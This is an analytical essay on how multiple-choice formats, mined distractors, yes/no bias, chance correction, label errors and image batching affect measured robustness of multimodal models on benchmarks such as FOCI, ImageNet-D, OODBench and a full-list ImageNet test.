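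This is only approximately true of a multimodal language model, as with random distractors, but the same bias should apply. The questions are as hard as possible for OpenCLIP, nearly as hard for models that make the same mistakes, and easier for models that make different mistakes.

OpenCLIP's scores are therefore a poor baseline for judging the 12 multimodal models. If Sun and colleagues tested the same version of OpenCLIP with similar prompts, it would score 26 points lower on FOCI's ImageNet-A questions than on its ImageNet questions, and 12 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch. The multimodal models score on average 1.8 points higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, and 5.2 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch. Some of them may be more robust than OpenCLIP, but they would look more robust on these questions even if they were not.

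Idefics-1, one of the 12 models, uses the image encoder of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. This is a larger model from the same project as the model that chose the options, and Sun and colleagues list the same training data for both. Idefics-1 has the lowest FOCI average, the largest drops on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, and the smallest rise on ImageNet-R. Its encoder could explain the drop on ImageNet-A, where OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 itself falls from 78.0% to 59.3%.

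That explanation works less well for ImageNet-Sketch. OpenCLIP models lose less accuracy there than OpenAI's do, yet Idefics-1 loses more than LLaVA 1.5, which has an OpenAI encoder. This pattern would arise if Idefics-1 shared OpenCLIP's confusions, but it might also come from differences in the models' training, and we can't tell which from a single model.

### Harder images can get easier options

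FOCI uses OpenCLIP to choose distractors separately for each image, so a shift in the images also changes the options. The distractors are usually closely related to the object if OpenCLIP recognises it, but they may be unrelated if OpenCLIP misclassifies the image.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe pictures of a swimming alligator that classifiers misclassified as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. If OpenCLIP made the same mistakes, the question would offer "American alligator", "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", and any model that could recognize a reptile would answer correctly. For a clear ImageNet photograph of an alligator, the options would probably include "African crocodile".

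This effect should be strongest on ImageNet-A, where OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 gets more than half the images wrong. ImageNet-A's cap on repeated confusions also spreads the errors over many pairs of classes, so two models are less likely to share them. This may be why eight of the 12 multimodal models do better on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, while only three of the 15 contrastive classifiers do. The multimodal models' lower scores on ImageNet probably contribute too, because these models make more errors there that the shorter list can remove.

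All this is inference, because Geigle and colleagues mined the distractors with only one model and did not analyse them. Repeating the test with distractors mined by a different encoder would show how much the scores depend on OpenCLIP's mistakes.

Another remedy is to choose distractors for each class instead of for each image. One of the formats in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* does this with a table of how often a supervised classifier confuses each pair of classes. A photograph and a painting of the same dog breed could then get the same three wrong names, so the two questions would differ only in the image.

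ImageNet-Sketch has the same 1,000 class names as ImageNet, so the number of candidate names can't distort the gap between scores on the two datasets. But OpenCLIP still chooses the options separately for each image. BLIP-2's 1.3-point drop may therefore mean that it recognises sketches almost as well as photographs, or that OpenCLIP chose easier distractors for the sketches.

### The same objects in six regions

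Geigle and colleagues also converted GeoDE, a dataset of 40 common kinds of object photographed in six regions. The questions for every region draw on the same 40 class names. Overall accuracy ranges from 74.7% for InstructBLIP Vicuna to 90.0% for InternLM XComposer 2.

Every model does worst on the images from Africa, scoring 1.9 to 4.2 points below its overall accuracy. All 12 models except LLaVA 1.5 do best on the images from Europe. The difference between Europe and Africa is 3.3 points for LLaVA 1.5 and Phi-3-Vision and 7.0 for MobileVLM V2. Geigle and colleagues attribute the difference to geographic bias in the data used to train the image encoders and the multimodal models.

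OpenCLIP may have the same bias. If it misclassifies more of the African images, their distractors could be easier for the other models to rule out, and the true difference between the regions would be larger than the measured one.

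## Questions with two possible answers: ImageNet-D and OODBench

A model that recognises nothing still gets about half of two-choice questions right. ImageNet-D, from 2024, offers two class names, and OODBench, from February 2026, asks for a yes or a no. Both benchmarks use contrastive models to find difficult images. Such images have become harder to find because, as Li and colleagues note, recent models are approaching the maximum score on the older distribution-shift test sets.

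### Generated images that four models got wrong

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) made the pictures in *ImageNet-D* with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They combined each of the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. The results include a backpack in a wheat field and a knitted backpack.

Most of these pictures were easy to classify. CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised 94% to 96% of them, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs. The team therefore kept only images that four "surrogate" models all misclassified: CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of it for larger images, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, and an ordinary ResNet-50. Graduate students then removed invalid images, and crowdworkers checked the labels. This left 4,835 images, of which 3,764 have unusual backgrounds, 498 unusual textures and 573 unusual materials.

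Classifiers choose from their usual class list, while a multimodal model is asked to choose the main object from two names. The first name is always the true class, and the second is the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 scores highest. This is like Geigle and colleagues' method, but with one mined distractor instead of three. For an image of a plunger on a badminton court, CLIP's top answer is "tennis racket", so the model has to choose between "plunger" and "tennis racket".

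### Correcting for chance

In the raw scores, MiniGPT-4 loses 16.8 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-D, while CLIP ViT-B/16 loses 46.1. But MiniGPT-4 can guess between two names, and CLIP has a long list. Chance-corrected accuracy puts random guessing at 0% and a perfect score at 100%, whatever the number of options k:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With two options, the chance-corrected score is twice the accuracy minus 100%, so every gap in accuracy doubles. The correction changes almost nothing with 1,000 options, the number assumed for the CLIP row. The table gives percentages.

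| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop | Corrected ImageNet | Corrected ImageNet-D | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 16.8 | 77.5 | 43.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 72.0 | 17.1 | 78.2 | 43.9 | 34.3 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 49.7 | 29.7 | 58.6 | −0.7 | 59.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 46.1 | 67.9 | 21.8 | 46.1 |

LLaVA's 49.7% on ImageNet-D is no better than random guessing between two answers. Its raw drop is 16 points smaller than CLIP's, but its corrected drop is 13 points larger. MiniGPT-4's drop is still smaller than CLIP's after the correction, but the gap shrinks from 29 points to 12. The smaller raw drops are therefore not evidence that multimodal models are more robust. The correction doesn't change the ranking of models that all choose between the same two names.

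### What the correction leaves out

The formula reverses the simple guessing model used earlier, so it also assumes even guessing. Guessing on ImageNet-D is likely to be uneven, which could raise or lower a model's score. The true class always comes first, so a model that tends to pick the first option gains points. The wrong option is a mistake that CLIP made, so a model that tends to make the same mistakes loses points.

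Suppose MiniGPT-4 picks the true class for a share g of the images it doesn't recognise. If g is the same on ImageNet and ImageNet-D, the share of images it recognises falls by 16.8/(1 − g) points, which is 24 points if g is 30% and 42 points if g is 60%. If g is 50% on ImageNet and 30% on ImageNet-D, the drop is only about 18 points.

A lower g on ImageNet-D is plausible because its wrong options are harder to reject. CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified every ImageNet-D image, so the wrong option is always its first choice. It classifies about three-quarters of ImageNet images correctly, and for those the wrong option is only its second choice. If CLIP ViT-L/14 answered the two-option questions itself, it would score 74.6% on ImageNet and 0% on ImageNet-D, and the formula would convert the 0% to −100%.

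LLaVA's image encoder comes from this same CLIP model, and LLaVA-1.5's comes from the version for larger images, which was also a surrogate. That could put both at a disadvantage, though MiniGPT-4, whose encoder comes from a different contrastive model, scores the same as LLaVA-1.5. The language model also matters, as two versions of LLaVA-NeXT with different language models score 72.9% and 64.8%.

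The correction also doesn't account for confusions between similar objects, which a short list hides. A model that would have called the plunger a broom can still choose "plunger" when the only other option is "tennis racket". This may explain all of MiniGPT-4's remaining 12-point advantage over CLIP ViT-B/16, which chose from the full list. Giving CLIP ViT-B/16 the same two names would be a simple test.

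### Photographs chosen by the same rule

A drop in accuracy on ImageNet-D could come from the strange backgrounds, textures and materials, or from keeping only images that other models had failed on. Zhang and colleagues provide a way to separate these causes by applying the same shared-failure rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs and testing three models on the ones it selected. Accuracy is again in percent.

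| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs the surrogates failed on | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |

All three models do worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D. LLaVA loses 38 points from selection alone, and it scores 8 points higher on the selected generated images than on the selected photographs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated images are about as good as real ones for finding failures that carry over to new models. That seems right, but it also means that selection alone can explain a drop as large as the one on ImageNet-D, so the drop can't be attributed to the unusual content.

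The selected photographs may be harder partly because more of them have wrong ImageNet labels or show several objects. People had checked ImageNet-D for both problems. Still, LLaVA's 41.4% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose CLIP's wrong answer more often than the official label, even though the official label came first. The chance-corrected score would be −17%, which can't be read as a share of images recognised.

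The most useful missing figure is the multimodal models' accuracy on the generated images before selection. CLIP ViT-L/14 was more accurate on those images than on ImageNet, so the multimodal models might well have been too. If so, the robustness gap before selection could be close to zero or negative.

Content matters to at least some classifiers. Zhang and colleagues further trained a ResNet-18 on generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly, and its ImageNet-D accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. The same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. Some of the network's errors must therefore have come from unfamiliarity with generated images or the odd combinations they show.

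ImageNet-A has the same ambiguity because it keeps photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. To measure what the content contributes in either case, an evaluator needs a baseline of ordinary photographs selected by the same rule.

### How OODBench builds its pairs

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an image contains a particular kind of object. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the data a model learned from. The images come from COCO and LVIS, which show everyday scenes, and from nuScenes and Cityscapes, which show streets seen from a car.

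The benchmark consists of pairs of an image and a category, such as an image of a living room and the category "book". CLIP and BLIP-2 score how well each category fits the image. A model flags a pair if its score is below 0.05 or another category scores higher. The pair counts as hard if both models flag it and as simple if only one does. After spot checks by people and the random removal of some pairs, the benchmark has about 18,000 questions on hard pairs and 22,000 on simple ones.

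Applied as written, the second test flags every object in an image except one. In a street scene with a person, a car and a bicycle, only one can have the highest score, even if all three are in plain view. Lin and colleagues intend to include objects that aren't the main subject, along with objects in unusual forms. But this makes OODBench different from a shift set, because an ordinary pair and a hard one can come from the same photograph. The drop between ordinary and hard pairs therefore partly measures whether a model detects background objects.

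The drop from ordinary to hard pairs may also reflect a change in the kind of question. Lin and colleagues say that they made the ordinary pairs by matching images and categories at random and excluding the flagged pairs. If the random category didn't have to be in the image, the object is absent in many ordinary pairs but present in every hard pair. It's easier to say that a living room contains no giraffe than to find a book on its shelves.

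These are GPT-4o's results, in percent:

| Pairs | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0 | 89.0 | 95.7 | 92.2 | 84.1 |
| Simple | 73.4 | 72.1 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 46.8 |
| Hard | 65.1 | 63.5 | 71.0 | 67.1 | 30.5 |

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" that the model gets right, and F1 again combines the two. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how closely the model's answers follow the correct ones, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score.

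GPT-4o's accuracy falls by 26.8 points from ordinary to hard pairs, or 53.6 points after correction for chance. The corrected accuracies are 83.9%, 46.7% and 30.3%, almost the same as the MCC values, because half the correct answers are "yes" and GPT-4o answers "yes" about half the time.

OODBench uses CLIP and BLIP-2 to select both groups in this comparison. The ordinary pairs are those that neither model flagged, and the hard pairs are those that both flagged. ImageNet-D at least compares its selected images with an unselected baseline.

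### Why each question comes in two versions

OODBench has two questions for each pair, such as "Does this image contain a book?" and "Does this image not contain a book?" The correct answers are opposite, so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%. With only the first question, a model that always said "yes" would score 100% on the hard pairs, and one that always said "no" would score 0%.

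Strong preferences for one word are common. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found that LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" to over 90% of questions on three benchmarks where "yes" is right only about half the time. They reduced the bias without retraining the model, by shifting attention in its last layers from the text before the image to the image and the question. On one of the benchmarks, this more than doubled the share of question pairs with both answers right. The model evidently already had the information it needed to avoid many of its original errors.

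Models can also favour "no". *VaPR* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL all favoured "yes" on another paired benchmark, but answered "no" more often than "yes" after being trained with its method. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for text-only models, turning neutral A-or-B questions in English into yes-or-no questions increased the answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%.

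*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no answer mixes the model's judgement with any preference for one of the words and any preference for the option printed first. OODBench reverses the question, which separates the judgement from both preferences. But it always prints "yes" before "no", so it can't separate the two preferences from each other.

The effect on OODBench is large. On hard pairs, recall is the accuracy on the "contain" questions, because the object is always present. Accuracy on the "not contain" questions is twice the overall accuracy, minus recall. The table gives the results for five models, in percent.

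| Model | "Contain" questions | "Not contain" questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 59.3 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 70.2 | 62.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemini | 65.9 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 57.1 | 76.5 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 41.5 | 85.0 | 63.2 |

GPT-4o leads LLaVA-NeXT by 30 points on the first kind of question and trails it by 26 on the second, so their overall scores are 2 points apart. LLaVA-NeXT answered "no" to about 72% of the questions on hard pairs, which lowers its score on the first kind and raises it on the second. It isn't simply ignoring the word "not", because it gets 84.8% on the ordinary pairs, where a model that did so would get only 50%.

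Asking both versions stops a biased model from scoring very high or very low, but the bias still affects the score. A model that misses the book and answers consistently gets both questions wrong. If it misses the book and answers "no" to both, it gets one right, even though its answers contradict each other.

Accuracy below 50% therefore means that the model got more pairs entirely wrong than entirely right. GPT-4o scores 41.7% on the hard pairs from LVIS, so it must have answered consistently but wrongly about many of the objects.

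Chan and colleagues also report paired accuracy, which gives credit only when both answers are right. Lin and colleagues' metrics don't include it. Given the two accuracies in the table, GPT-4o's paired accuracy on hard pairs must be between 30% and 59%, and the published scores aren't enough to narrow this range.

### When "no" means two things

OODBench scores a reply by looking for the word "yes" or "no", which can make a false reply to a negative question count as correct. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the image contains a book, and GPT-4o is asked whether the image does not contain one. It replies, "No, the image does not contain a book." The expected answer is "no", so the keyword rule should mark this reply correct, although the sentence is false.

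The opposite happens in a street scene full of people. The prompt asks GPT-4o whether the image does not contain a person and instructs it to go through the information step by step. GPT-4o replies, "Yes, the image contains people." It correctly identifies the people but gives the wrong keyword, "Yes" instead of "No."

Replies like this may explain some of the odd results with step-by-step prompts. Such a prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs from 92.0% to 78.1%. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 63.4% on questions where the right answer is "no", but only from 95.7% to 92.9% where it is "yes". Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning can reinforce false assumptions about unfamiliar images, but this drop occurred on ordinary pairs, and the model may often have seen the object and chosen the wrong word. Asking it to choose between "There is a book" and "There is no book" would avoid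 the ambiguity.

### Choosing the hard objects with a detector

Lin and colleagues built a second hard set from COCO to check whether their hard pairs are just ordinary difficult cases. They ran YOLOv8, a network that locates and names objects, and kept the objects with the lowest confidence scores. The models answered the same kinds of questions about both sets. Accuracy is given in percent, for COCO images only.

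| Model | Ordinary pairs | Hard for CLIP and BLIP-2 | Hard for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9 | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 89.9 | 74.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 70.5 | 82.5 |
| Gemini | 91.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 |
| InternVL2 8B | 92.8 | 65.2 | 85.1 |

LLaVA-NeXT beats Gemini by 8 points on one hard set and loses to it by 29 on the other. Across all nine models tested, the drops on the two sets correlate at −0.65, so models that do relatively well on one tend to do badly on the other. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that OODBench contains a distinct kind of difficulty. The negative correlation is also a reason not to treat either ranking as a general measure of robustness.

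The choice of contrastive models for selecting pairs seems to matter much less. When Lin and colleagues replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with GroupViT and LiT, the accuracy of the four models they tested changed by at most 2.2 points. Pairs that are hard for CLIP also aren't necessarily harder for models built on CLIP than for other models. LLaVA-NeXT has a CLIP image encoder, yet it loses 15 points on the COCO pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 both flagged, compared with 23 for GPT-4o and 28 for InternVL2.

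## All 1,000 class names in the prompt: Kisel et al.

GPT-4o correctly classifies 99.6% of 625 ImageNet photographs when each question offers the correct name and three random ones, but only 74.7% when the prompt lists all 1,000 class names. Both figures come from *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), in which Kisel, Volkov and colleagues tested the same models on the same images in several formats. The table gives accuracy in percent, scored against ImageNet's original labels.

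| Model | 3 random distractors | 3 nearest names by BERT | 3 from a classifier's confusions | All 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3 | 93.1 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3 | 88.6 | 79.9 | 42.6 |

With random distractors, the easiest format, the four models score within 0.4 points of each other. This hides almost all of the difference between them, since they are 32 points apart when given the full list of class names.

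Liu and colleagues used the BERT method for their harder distractors. It produces some hard questions, with "typewriter keyboard" as a distractor for "computer keyboard", and some easy ones, with "shower cap" for "lens cap". The distractors in the next column are classes that EVA-02, a supervised classifier, tends to confuse with the right one. GPT-4o scores 9 points lower with these than with random distractors, more than twice the drop with the BERT distractors.

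Even these questions are much easier than the full list. Guessing explains little of the difference, since correcting for chance lowers GPT-4o's accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.5%. Lookalikes explain more, because a class may have ten of them and each question includes at most three. The full list also contains other true answers, such as "desk" for a photograph labelled "computer keyboard", which Kisel et al. kept out of the distractors. When they accepted any true name, GPT-4o's full-list accuracy rose to 81.3%, so marking true answers wrong may account for up to 7 of the 16 points between the last two columns.

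The published margins of error for the four-option scores are at most about 0.3 points, but they cover only variation between repeated runs on the same 625 photographs. A different sample of photographs could move a score of 75% by about 3 points either way.

### How the full-list test works

The main experiments use 31,250 validation photographs, 50 from each of 625 classes. Kisel and colleagues left out most wild animals, which people without training in zoology can't label reliably, but kept the dog breeds. The prompt still lists all 1,000 class names.

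GPT-4o was prompted to choose the name that best represents the main subject of the image, while the three open models were prompted only to return a class name from the list. About 38% of the photographs show objects from more than one class, so the extra instruction may have given GPT-4o a small advantage.

A fifth model, PaliGemma 2, can't take a prompt this long. It answered only in the open-ended format and scored 37.1%. Its prompt was a general request for a description, while the other models got detailed instructions to be specific, so its score isn't comparable with theirs.

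### Answers that aren't on the list

Models sometimes reply with a name that isn't on the list, despite clear instructions. InternVL3.5 did this for 0.9% of the photographs, GPT-4o for 5.3%, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. Under strict scoring, all these replies count as wrong.

Many out-of-list answers are reasonable, though researchers often call them hallucinations. Qwen3-VL answered "Brooklyn bridge" for a photograph labelled "suspension bridge" and "camera lens" for one labelled "lens cap". GPT-4o answered "seagull" for a bird that the annotators called an albatross, and ImageNet has no class for seagulls. Depending on the model, 22% to 36% of the out-of-list answers consist entirely of words from one of the listed names, as "keyboard" would for "computer keyboard". Up to 3% exactly match a name from OpenAI's version of the class list, which differs from the prompt's.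 The models may have remembered those names from training. About 6% of GPT-4o's out-of-list answers were refusals such as "I don't know".

Kisel and colleagues repair these answers with the nearest-name rule they also use for open-ended questions. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to run again. Scoring all 1,000 class names as possible replies would also guarantee a valid answer, but they say it takes 1,000 times as long as generating a single reply.

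The repair fails more often than it succeeds. Kisel and colleagues report success rates of 31% to 44%, but these include photographs that show no ImageNet object, for which they count every answer as correct. Without those photographs, the repair produces a correct label for 40% of LLaVA-OneVision's out-of-list answers, 32% of Qwen3-VL's, 23% of GPT-4o's and 21% of InternVL3.5's. In some failures, the model must have misidentified the object. In others, its answer may have been right but the nearest name wrong, and the published counts don't separate the two.

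### The best format depends on the model

The next table compares strict full-list scoring, the repaired version and open-ended questions on all 31,250 photographs. Scores are again percentages, measured against the original labels. The open-ended prompt includes an instruction to give the most specific label possible, examples such as "blue morpho butterfly" and a warning against answers like "dog".

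| Model | Full list, strict | Full list, repaired | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 score higher with the list than without it, but Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision score lower with it, even after the repair. LLaVA-OneVision gains almost 19 points over its strict score when the prompt contains no class names, so it evidently recognises many objects whose names it can't pick out of a list of 1,000.

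The ranking of the two models also depends on the format. InternVL3.5 beats LLaVA-OneVision by 21 points under strict scoring but loses to it by 3 on open-ended questions. Earlier studies had found that models generally did worse without a list of class names. Kisel and colleagues attribute this to string matching and match by embedding instead, an approach inspired by a similarity measure in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*.

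The score also depends on the text encoder. Qwen3-VL's open-ended answers score 57.7% with Sentence-BERT and 68.7% with Qwen's own embedding model. The higher figure uses several template sentences for each class name, as CLIP's developers did, and falls to 59.3% without them.

For each model, the table uses whichever encoder gave the highest open-ended accuracy on these same photographs. LLaVA-OneVision's open-ended score is higher than both of its full-list scores with every encoder tested. But whether Qwen3-VL does better without a list depends partly on the encoder. With Sentence-BERT and templates, its open-ended score is 60.4%, which is below its strict score.

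### Names or numbers

An evaluator could try to prevent out-of-list answers by numbering the classes and asking for a number. Kisel and colleagues tested this on the 625 photographs. Three of the four models stopped giving out-of-list answers, but all four became less accurate.

| Model | Accuracy with numbers | Accuracy with names | Out-of-list answers with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.2 | 74.2 | 23 |
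| InternVL3.5 | 57.6 | 63.7 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 48.0 | 64.2 | 61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7.7 | 42.6 | 168 |

LLaVA-OneVision scores 7.7% when it answers with class numbers, but it names over 40% of the same photographs correctly, so the 7.7% can't be a measure of its vision. To give a number, a model has to recognise the object, find its name in the list and copy the number next to it. Copying the wrong number produces a valid but wrong class, which the evaluator can't tell from a recognition error. When a model answers with a name that isn't in the list, the evaluator can at least see that something went wrong, and often what the model meant.

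### Several images in one request

Sending several images with each prompt saves money because the model processes the list of 1,000 names only once per request. Kisel and colleagues compared one, five and ten images per request. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at about 74% and Qwen3-VL's at about 64%, but LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 42.6% with one image to 34.9% with five and 27.2% with ten. Its accuracy dropped most on the later images in a request. On one small group of photographs, it was 56% when each was sent alone and 27% when each was the last of five.

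They therefore gave LLaVA-OneVision one image at a time, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL ten. InternVL3.5 accepts only one image per request. This seems a fair way to get the best results from each model at a reasonable price, but it affects the comparison of out-of-list answers. On the 625 photographs, Qwen3-VL gave 28 such answers with one image per request and 61 with ten. Its rate of 10.5% in the main experiment might have been about half as high with one image per request.

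The order of the images has a larger effect. The team used 6,250 photographs, ten from each class, to compare requests that mixed images at random with requests in which all ten images came from the same class. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model and labels | Mixed classes | Same class |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original labels | 75.8 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o, corrected labels | 80.8 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, original labels | 63.5 | 77.0 |
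| Qwen3-VL, corrected labels | 70.8 | 78.2 |

When all ten images in a request came from the same class, the models often gave them the same label. If they recognised a few, they could label the rest correctly without recognising them. GPT-4o's results show that these extra correct answers don't come from better vision. It normally scores higher against the corrected labels, but with same-class requests it scores higher against the original ones. Some photographs in each class have the wrong original label, and a model that gives every image in a request the same label reproduces those errors.

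This is especially risky for robustness tests. ImageNet's validation photographs come in a single folder in mixed order, whereas shift sets usually come with one folder per class. A program that sends the files in order, ten at a time, would mix the classes on ImageNet but group them on the shift set. ImageNetV2 has ten images per class, so every request would contain all the images of one class.

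Suppose GPT-4o scores 75.8% on ImageNet and would score 65.8% on a shift set with the images shuffled. If grouping adds the same 10 points there as it did on ImageNet, the measured gap is zero. Grouping could add more on a shift set, because the model can use a few easy images to infer the labels of the hard ones, and a shift set has more hard ones. But if most of the images in a request are unrecognisable, the model may copy a wrong label instead. Shuffling the files or sending one image at a time avoids the problem. If an evaluation reports neither the number of images per request nor their order, readers can't rule the problem out.

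Repeating a test matters far less than the factors above. GPT-4o's answers vary slightly even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness, but the margin of error for its average score over 31 runs on the 625 photographs was only 0.2 points.

### Corrected labels

Kisel and colleagues also had people relabel all 31,250 photographs, marking every ImageNet object they could find. They found one class in 58% of the photographs, several in 38% and none in 4%. Under the new labels, an answer counts as correct if it matches any of the photograph's labels. Under both the old and new labels, the team treats a dozen pairs of classes as interchangeable, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop computer".

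The table shows the change for seven of the 13 models. For each multimodal model, it uses the better format. The last column shows the reduction in the error rate as a share of the original error rate.

| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | multimodal | 37.1 | 47.9 | +10.8 | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal | 68.7 | 76.7 | +7.9 | 25% |
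| GPT-4o | multimodal | 76.4 | 82.4 | +6.0 | 25% |
| SigLIP | contrastive | 82.4 | 86.5 | +4.0 | 23% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | contrastive | 84.1 | 87.1 | +3.0 | 19% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 88.2 | 88.9 | +0.7 | 6% |
| EVA-02 | supervised | 90.1 | 90.0 | −0.1 | none |

Kisel and colleagues conclude that multimodal models benefit most from corrected labels. This is true in percentage points, where GPT-4o's gap to SigLIP 2 shrinks from 7.7 to 4.8. But models that make more errors have more to gain from a more lenient standard. As a share of their errors, multimodal models and contrastive classifiers benefit about equally, and both differ clearly from supervised classifiers. Supervised classifiers were trained on ImageNet's own labels, so they could have learned the original annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

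Part of the gain comes from the photographs with no ImageNet object, for which every answer counts as correct. This can add as much as 4.3 points, and it adds the most for models that rarely matched the original labels on those photographs.

The new labels also contain errors. The annotators rechecked the photographs whose original label they had rejected. When they had chosen a single new label and GPT-4o disagreed with it, they discarded their own label about half the time. GPT-4o's answer may have swayed them, since they could see it during this check, although they did not know its source.

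The pattern also reverses for some of the animals that the main experiment left out. When an expert relabels 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets, GPT-4o rises from 64.2% to 84.3% and SigLIP 2 from 67.9% to 91.8%. SigLIP 2's lead doubles from 3.8 points to 7.5, so the smaller lead in the main experiment may not hold for all 1,000 classes.

### What this would do to a robustness gap

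All these results are for ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they give only the baseline accuracy from which a robustness gap is measured. But that baseline depends heavily on the format. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same 625 photographs ranges from 70.2% to 99.6% across formats, a wider range than many of the gaps measured with shift sets.

Label errors in ImageNet can make a gap look too small. The hand-checked labels of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are probably cleaner than ImageNet's. Suppose GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 both scored 70% on a shift set with perfect labels. Their gaps would be 6.4 and 14.1 points if the baseline used ImageNet's original labels, and 12.4 and 17.1 points if it used the corrected ones. The original labels would understate GPT-4o's gap by 6 points and SigLIP 2's by 3, which would make GPT-4o look more robust relative to SigLIP 2 than it is.

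Out-of-list answers can have the opposite effect. They are more common on photographs that show no ImageNet object, where LLaVA-OneVision's rate rises from 26.8% to 42.5% and GPT-4o's from 5.3% to 16.4%. Models might also give more out-of-list answers on unfamiliar images of ordinary classes, for instance by answering "origami frog" when the list has only real frogs.

Let o be the share of out-of-list answers, c the accuracy of the remaining answers and s the success rate of the repair. Then

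strict accuracy = (1 − o) × c

repaired accuracy = (1 − o) × c + o × s

For LLaVA-OneVision on ImageNet, o is 26.8% and c works out to 59.3%. If a shift raised o to 42.5% and changed nothing else, strict accuracy would fall from 43.4% to 34.1%, a gap of 9 points. If s stayed at about 35%, its value against the original labels, repaired accuracy would fall from 52.7% to 48.8%, a gap of 4 points. c and s would probably fall too, because naming and matching both get harder when the object is unclear. Reporting o separately for each set would at least show readers how much of the gap it could explain.

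Nobody seems to have tested these models in all the formats on a shift set, so it's unclear whether the formats would rank in the same order there. InternVL3.5 loses 5 points on photographs without a class list, and it could lose more on paintings if it starts describing the painting. A direct test would compare accuracy on ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, using the same class list, encoder and number of images per request.

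### Shapes hidden in scenes

One full-list test does use unusual images. Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) introduced IllusionBench in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Its images show scenes whose parts form the outline of something else, such as a village whose houses form the shape of a cat. They made the images with Stable Diffusion and ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generated picture follow a given outline. One part of the benchmark, IllusionBench-IN, combines 48 outlines of 16 kinds of object with 11 scenes, for a total of nearly 7,000 images. People identified 95.6% of the shapes in a sample.

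Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gave three multimodal models these images, one image per request, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names in the prompt. They sorted the chosen class names into 16 groups for the shapes and 11 for the scenes. Shape recall is the share of images whose chosen name belongs to the right shape group.

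| Model | Shape recall (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with "developmental" training | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder | 16.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50 with ordinary training | 8.7 |

The network at the top is Lu and colleagues' own. Its training images start out blurred, faint and nearly grey and gradually become clearer, roughly as a child's eyesight does.

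The full list makes this comparison more even than most. All the models choose from ImageNet's classes, and the same groups apply to all of them, so GPT-4o's failure to beat a small CLIP model is informative. Short option lists would have made that result harder to establish.

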